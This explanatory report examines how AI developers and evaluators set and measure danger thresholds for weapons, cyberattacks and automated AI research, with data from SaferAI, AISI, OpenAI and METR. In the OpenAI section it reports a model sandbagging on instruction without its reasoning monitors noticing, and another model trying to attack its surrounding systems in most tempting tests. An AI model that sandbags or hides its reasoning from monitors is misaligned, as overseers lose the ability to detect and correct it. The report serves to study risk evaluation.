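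Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, The Next Web reports. Under the new wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. It must enable a well-funded team to design and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and that weapon must be capable of causing harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely.

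The difference affects how Anthropic classifies its recent models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That description is close to the threshold's old wording, so the model might well have crossed the threshold as previously worded. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now considers only that scenario.

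Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the later Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says the case rested mostly on human testers' findings that the model lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for this threshold since May. There is therefore little automated evidence that could trigger an automatic halt, and the policy does not require one. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share its findings with policymakers.

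## Cyberattacks: an attempt to compute harm from benchmark scores

Cyberattacks happen every day and many victims record what they lost, so a model of the harm from AI should be easier to validate for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has made the most explicit attempt to build one. Its researchers start from an AI model's score on a hacking benchmark and estimate how much more damage attackers could do with the model's help. They argue that a developer who measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient.

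### A pilot study of one step

SaferAI began with a small pilot, which Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They imagined a criminal group attacking a large American company and divided the scenario into six parts: the number of such groups, the number of attempts, three steps that must each succeed, and the damage. The pilot covered only one of the steps, creating and installing malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25% chance of success at this step without an AI model.

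The researchers measured capability with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, cybersecurity experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if they used a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. This is expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgements into numbers. The experts wrote down an estimate, discussed it with others and then revised it. One expert lowered an estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion.

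Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what was being asked. The other five estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that solved the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The experts worked in two groups. For a model whose hardest puzzle had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, final estimates in one group ranged from 35% to 45%, while everyone in the other group said 27% or 28%. The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that solves difficult puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought the puzzles were too self-contained to represent real malicious software, which involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

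Both groups knew exactly what the model could do on the test but disagreed about what that meant for an attack. Measuring the model more precisely would not have settled the argument, because they disagreed about the test's validity. The researchers concluded that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommended uplift studies that come closer to real attacks.

Harder puzzles did not always lead to higher estimates, either. Five experts gave estimates for both the 42-minute puzzle and one that had taken two hours, and the averages were 36% and 35%. One of them thought the longer puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because they saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. They also had only 15 minutes for each puzzle.

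### Nine scenarios and four factors

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method to whole attacks. Their nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable governments. Others include sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them unless the victim pays. The calculation is the same for each scenario:

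expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The researchers first used published data on attacks and reviews by specialists to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software flaws. They did this for the best models of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a hypothetical model that solved every task.

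A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram of quantities that influence one another, with a range of likely values for each quantity given the ones that feed into it. Here, the benchmark score feeds into all four factors. One factor, the chance of success, is split into steps because an attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step given success at the one before, and the network multiplies the results. This is similar to following one path through an event tree in the Reactor Safety Study. With five steps at 80% each, an attack succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each step modestly, to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time, nearly twice as often.

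Human experts supplied estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 best guesses, for ten parts of the attack at five levels of capability, with a range and reasons for each guess. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

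The last stage uses Monte Carlo sampling to show how uncertain the result is. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get a yearly loss. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the losses reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

### How the uncertainty grows

The following numbers are invented. Each factor's central estimate could be double or half the true value, which would be quite good precision for a count of criminals.

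| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Damage per success | $0.5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $6.25 million | $100 million | $1.6 billion |

The highest loss is 256 times the lowest, though each factor varies at most fourfold. If the four errors are independent, they will rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction. Applying the root-sum-of-squares method used for reactor instruments to the logarithms of the factors then gives a range of $25 million to $400 million. But an expert who overestimates the number of attackers may well overestimate the damage too, which widens the range back towards 256-fold, so the computer draws all the values from one expert at a time.

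A rule that halted development if the expected loss exceeded $200 million would be hard to apply here. The central estimate is half the limit, but if each range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the true figure has about a one in five chance of exceeding the limit. Someone would have to decide beforehand how large a chance to accept, as nuclear regulators did with the 95/95 criterion.

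The width of the ranges also affects the average. Very high losses pull it up, so the average in this example is about $143 million, not $100 million. If someone kept the same central estimates but was more confident in them, using ranges of a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the average would fall by almost a quarter, to about $109 million, without any change in the attacks.

Something like this evidently happened in SaferAI's results. The best models of 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios but decreased it for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates for a world without AI, and that this lowered the average.

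### Where the estimates disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. A threshold meant to stop development would presumably be near the hard end of the scale, where the experts disagreed most about quantities.

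The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were as much as 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human ones implied a much larger increase in risk from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. The same limit on expected losses would therefore translate into very different benchmark scores depending on whose estimates were used. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks, so a model could cross a risk threshold and then drop back below it as it improved.

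Murray and colleagues consider their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. They also list several omissions. The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to the model's abilities, so it doesn't account for safeguards, and it leaves out improvements in defence. It also covers only misuse by people. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. None of the nine scenarios covers a model that reaches real systems without an attacker's instructions.

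Once the estimates are fixed, anyone who enters the same benchmark score will get essentially the same spread of losses. An automatic halt could use this calculation because it is reproducible, but that does not make it valid. The researchers acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data links a benchmark score to a change in any of the four factors, so the link is based entirely on expert judgement.

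### Checking the predictions against real attacks

To validate the harm model, someone would have to publish its predictions in advance and compare them with what happened. One prediction might be that successful ransomware attacks on small companies in one country will rise from 1,000 a year to 1,500 once criminals can use an AI model with a certain benchmark score. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce that rise, because *z*, calculated in the same rough way as for the clinical trials, would be 500 ÷ √2,500, or 10. The comparable test for biological attacks would have taken more than a century.

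It would be much harder to show that AI was responsible. Ransom payments and recovery costs can vary sharply from year to year, criminal groups change their methods, and there is no control group of criminals without access to AI. A more convincing test would use the differences between scenarios. In SaferAI's calculation, 2025 models had the largest effect on fraudulent emails from amateurs, and no effect or a negative one on top-level espionage. If losses later rose in that pattern, a general crime wave would not easily explain it.

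The records are incomplete too. Victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputations, and hardly anyone counts failed attempts. Researchers might therefore be able to check the total loss but not the individual factors. An estimate with twice the true number of attackers and half the true chance of success would still give the correct total, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge a safeguard that affected only one of those factors.

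British officials made predictions and observations in 2026, though none as precise as this. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking and defence within months. Software makers then fixed flaws at record rates, but by 22 September attacks had not risen comparably, according to Martin. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws at that point. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI.

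These statements are compatible, because criminals can switch to AI tools without carrying out more attacks overall. They also offer some support for the view that greater capability leads to more AI-assisted attacks, but the forecast used the word "marked" rather than a number, and nobody had tied it to a test score. NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement in November did give a timeframe, predicting AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

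*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. In SaferAI's terms, AI had apparently made attempts cheaper and more numerous. A capability threshold for the newest and most capable model would not detect that change.

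Even a successful check against ordinary crime would not test estimates of the far larger harms that concern OpenAI's framework. A thousand attacks costing $1 million each have the same expected loss, $1 billion, as a 1% chance of one attack costing $100 billion. Years of incident data could confirm an estimate of losses from the smaller attacks but provide almost no evidence about the larger one. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme losses separately because experts find them difficult to estimate by intuition.

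### What the hardest cyber range measured

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. Attacking a range is closer to a real attack than solving a set of puzzles, because the model has to get through the whole network by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI range, which represented a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

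AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none, and it followed many standard security practices. The results, from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, were very clear:

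| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network, under these conditions, is very probably higher. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

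The conditions were favourable to the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that OpenAI's protections against harmful hacking were switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. In July, AISI had said that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms. The score is therefore not simply a lower bound on what a criminal could do with the public version of the model against a well-defended company.

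The test gives better evidence about the chance of success than about SaferAI's other three factors, though only for an undefended network. The low cost suggests that people could afford many attempts. The results give no evidence of how many people would try or how much a successful attack would cost the victim.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, gives a more mixed picture of the model. It used challenges involving real software and hardware, which Irregular sorts by difficulty. The model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none in the top category, "Elite". A halt triggered by completing Zero Energy would have applied to this model, but one triggered by solving an Elite challenge would not. Oddly, the model did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. SaferAI's method describes a model by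 the hardest task it can solve and assumes it can solve everything easier, so uneven results like these make the method's input unreliable.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

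In the tests behind OpenAI's rating, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score is of limited use as a measurement because a more capable model would get the same score. OpenAI was also worried that Astra might have seen the flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In the expert-led tests, it broke out of a browser and also took full control of a protected operating system.

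These results and AISI's later ones support the rating, but they give no estimate of the likely damage. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it did not say in its announcement how large the risk was before or after the safeguards.

Under the framework, OpenAI should halt at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only part of its work on Astra. It identified two routes to severe harm that the safeguards had to cover: people misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions on its own.

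To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests, placed stricter limits on users it considers risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. The company accepted that this would also delay some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

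A figure like this could supply the factor that SaferAI left out, the chance that an attacker gets access to the model's full abilities, but it would need adjusting. If 8.5% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's further layers of screening and its ability to act against suspicious accounts could lower that chance. A usable estimate would need data on how persistent attackers fare against the whole system.

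OpenAI added monitors to guard against unauthorised actions. They read the model's written reasoning and can stop it in the middle of a task. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned work, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. This makes the monitors a weaker safeguard and sandbagging harder to rule out.

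Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same Critical rating when it released the model in November. OpenAI can still release a model with this rating if it considers the safeguards adequate, but the rating restricts how people can use the model.

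## AI research automation: a threshold met on expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI models that speed up AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

### A harm with no past cases

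Faster AI research would cause harm only indirectly. The fear is that AI models will do more and more of the work of building their successors, and that each new model will speed up the next. People might then lose track of how the models work and what they are doing, and a model that nobody had properly checked could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", and that people might then struggle to understand and control them.

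Developers can collect evidence on whether AI speeds up their research, but they know much less about how fast research can go before oversight fails. No catastrophe of this kind has happened. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, but people directed that work, so it is a poor guide to what happens when they no longer do. To validate a measure of research speed, someone would have to watch several companies accelerate by different amounts and see which of them lost control. The first such incident could be the catastrophe, whereas forecasters can check predictions about ransomware against many incidents each year.

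### What the threshold requires

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company model can meet Anthropic's threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also meet it through a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Several conditions apply to the doubling:

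- Anthropic must "observe or expect" it.
- The comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- AI automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly. In August, it reported that research was accelerating by less than a factor of two. On 2 November, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold and admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold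 because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The last two statements are compatible because the system card assessed only that model, while the announcement was about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let expectations count is that measured progress lags behind actual progress. Suppose that progress suddenly doubles in speed, and that a company measures its pace over the previous 12 months. After six months, the measured pace is only 1.5 times the old one, because half of the period came before the change. It doesn't reach 2 times until a full year after the change, and by then the models have improved as much as they would have in two years at the old rate.

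But a threshold that a company can meet by expectation depends on the company's forecasts, and Anthropic published little about its own. As Zinner points out, the filing gives neither the size nor the timing of the expected acceleration, and doesn't identify the models that would bring it about.

The policy doesn't require a halt at this threshold. Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and reports that outsiders will review. Its two promises to delay development cover models past this threshold, so they may matter more now, but both also depend on what competitors are doing. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

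### Measuring ability in human working time

Telling whether progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of progress. The best-known scale for AI is the time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe METR's method in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assembled 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Software engineers typically made about four attempts in total at each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks without usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, METR used an expert's estimate instead. AI models then attempted each task several times, but how long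 they took does not affect the measurement.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. A more capable model has a higher *α*, and *β* describes how sharply its success rate falls each time the task length doubles. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is *t* = 2^(*α*/*β*).

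In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only 1 hour 10 minutes. These two points imply a *β* of about 0.41. On that curve, the model would succeed at about 40% of 24-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

A 50% chance of success on 12-hour tasks is an average across tasks. Models tend to succeed reliably at some tasks of a given length and fail reliably at others. If repeated runs of a model on a task were independent, the fitted curves imply that about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. Predicting whether a model could automate a particular piece of research would therefore require knowing which kind of task it was.

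### Where the scale runs out

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the interval covers about 15 months of progress.

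The interval is wide partly because the fitted curve is shallow. With a *β* of 0.41, an error of 10 percentage points in the success rate near the middle of the curve moves the horizon by a factor of about two. There were also few hard tasks left. Only 19 were estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Experts had often guessed the human times for the longest tasks, which adds error. The top of the interval is 66 hours, but the longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, so the upper figure depends on extending the curve past the data.

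The error is also lopsided, with an upper limit 5.5 times the central estimate and a lower limit a little under half of it. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a test, the results can rule out weak capability but can't establish how capable the model is.

Suppose a developer wanted to stop before any model reached a 40-hour horizon, roughly a working week. If future estimates had the same proportional error, the developer would need a warning threshold of about 7 hours (40 ÷ 5.5). Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, would have fallen below it. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, would have crossed it, although its central estimate was less than a third of the 40-hour limit.

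Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that the concept of a time horizon still makes sense for much longer tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a team can usually split up a project of several months. If AI agents could do the same, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it. But if it works even partly, a model's time horizon could understate what a team of agents can do.

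METR updated its measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks resemble choosing a research direction more than routine coding does, but people have to mark some of them. Covering real research better can therefore make scores less reproducible, and an automatic halt needs reproducible scores.

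### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI models with a curve that lets that amount vary. They found that difficulty hardly rises for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

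The new curve better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting than the old one did. It also moved some models' horizons outside METR's original 95% intervals. The overall trend changed much less. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and then rescaled the results, they got almost the same chart as METR. They don't dispute the exponential growth it shows.

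A rule to halt at a fixed time horizon would depend on the absolute values, which are the weaker part of the evidence. Anthropic's threshold depends on a trend, but detecting a change in a trend also requires a scale whose units stay the same size. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could include another range where difficulty barely rises with task length, or rises unusually steeply, which METR's standard method would miss. A model crossing a range where difficulty barely rises would appear to accelerate even if its ability improved steadily.

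The method may also not work for other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier research in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success on video understanding and on a wide range of economically useful tasks. They assume, without testing it, that METR's tasks are representative of real-world tasks.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. For 1 September 2026, Naam puts the best available 80% horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

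These ratios are uncertain because Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. That figure is also for the leading model at the time, which OpenAI or Google staff may not have been using. When Naam compares each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

Critics have also pointed out that impossible tasks can greatly lower an 80% horizon. If 15% of real requests are impossible as written, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, this would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to about 7, even though the model's ability hadn't changed.

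Still, a gap of 30 or 40 times is large, and the data on internal work are closer to what Anthropic's threshold is about. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, so the two kinds of evidence differ on the trend as well as the level. A rule that stopped development at an eight-hour horizon with 80% success would already have taken effect on Naam's benchmark estimate, but would be far from taking effect on the companies' own figures.

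### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR an unusual amount of access to its internal data. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, finishing on 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the scores included those of unreleased models. METR did not ask for access to test these models itself, and did not receive it. METR took no payment, but one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

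METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace | Does it reach 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 | No |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | Only the upper part |
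| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 | Some do |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | Roughly |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the error in each model's score. The wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 reflects different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The flat stretch in the time horizon raises much the same problem. If a model's score rises by 10 points one year and 19 the next, progress has nearly doubled only if the later points were as hard to gain as the earlier ones, and has barely changed if they were half as hard.

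The apparent trend also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. However, METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later increase. Models are also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, and good results on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier research.

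METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI.

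Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The secrecy may well be justified, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that the threshold is meant to control, but the public can see only part of the argument for METR's conclusion.

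### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The polls also measured something different from the threshold, because researchers who work 12 times faster don't produce better models 12 times faster. They still have to wait for training runs, and many of their extra experiments will fail.

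Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster AI methods must improve to double the overall rate of progress. Models improve because developers use more training compute and find better methods. If each normally accounts for half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old pace, methods must improve three times as fast, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If methods normally account for two-thirds of the progress, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

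Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would then take four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, which is close to what the staff reported.

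The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumptions. If methods account for half of normal growth and the pace of discovery rises with labour to the power of 0.5, a 12-fold increase in labour would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, ignoring the loss of easy discoveries. With a power of 0.3, progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. The same poll could therefore put Anthropic on either side of the threshold. Kwa, of METR, tried to infer the speed-up from the amount of code Anthropic produces, and notes that others at METR reject his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

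### Could a rule have reached the same verdict?

METR's central estimate was 1.9, so the threshold would have been unmet under a rule that simply compared that estimate with 2. It would have been met, as Anthropic concluded, under a rule that allowed for error by treating the threshold as met unless the whole confidence interval was below 2. If the interval kept the same proportions, the threshold would count as met under this second rule once the central estimate reached about 1.4.

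It would probably have done so months earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic's public August report put the acceleration below two, but METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a figure of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it in July.

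Such a rule would settle only the question of speed. Someone would still have to decide whether AI had caused a substantial part of the acceleration, and METR's 80% was a subjective estimate. A rule could also use forecasts if the company fixed the forecasting method in advance and recorded its accuracy. Recent forecasts have often been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In January 2026, Cotra's central forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by March she had raised it to more than 100. A developer could add a margin for such errors, but a few forecasts made during a period of rapid change are weak evidence for how large it should be.

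One advantage of expert judgement is that it can draw on evidence that nobody listed beforehand. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field supported that conclusion. A rule tied to the survey would have given the right answer in this case, but on weak evidence that might have led to a wrong answer the next time.

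Assessors did not all reach the same judgement here, though. Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's November assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The METR team that wrote the assessment was not unanimous even about the rate of progress. An automatic rule would remove some of that disagreement, but a trusted outsider would still have to check the confidential data used to apply the rule.

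No choice of estimate or margin would show how the threshold relates to harm. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. A threshold can be useful as an early warning that leads to closer monitoring, even without a known level of risk behind it, because a false alarm does relatively little harm. To justify a halt at the same point, Anthropic would need evidence that oversight starts to fail when progress reaches twice its old pace, rather than 1.5 or five times.

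## Limits on pretraining loss and training compute

METR had trouble judging Anthropic's pace partly because models were already close to the maximum score on many benchmarks. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has no such maximum. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using it to set shared limits on AI development. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with reasons not to rely on it alone. Governments already use a cruder quantity, training compute, to decide which models their laws cover. A developer can measure both precisely for its own models, but nobody has tested how either relates to harm.

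### What pretraining loss measures

Developers train a language model in two main stages, and pretraining loss describes the result of only the first. In that stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward.

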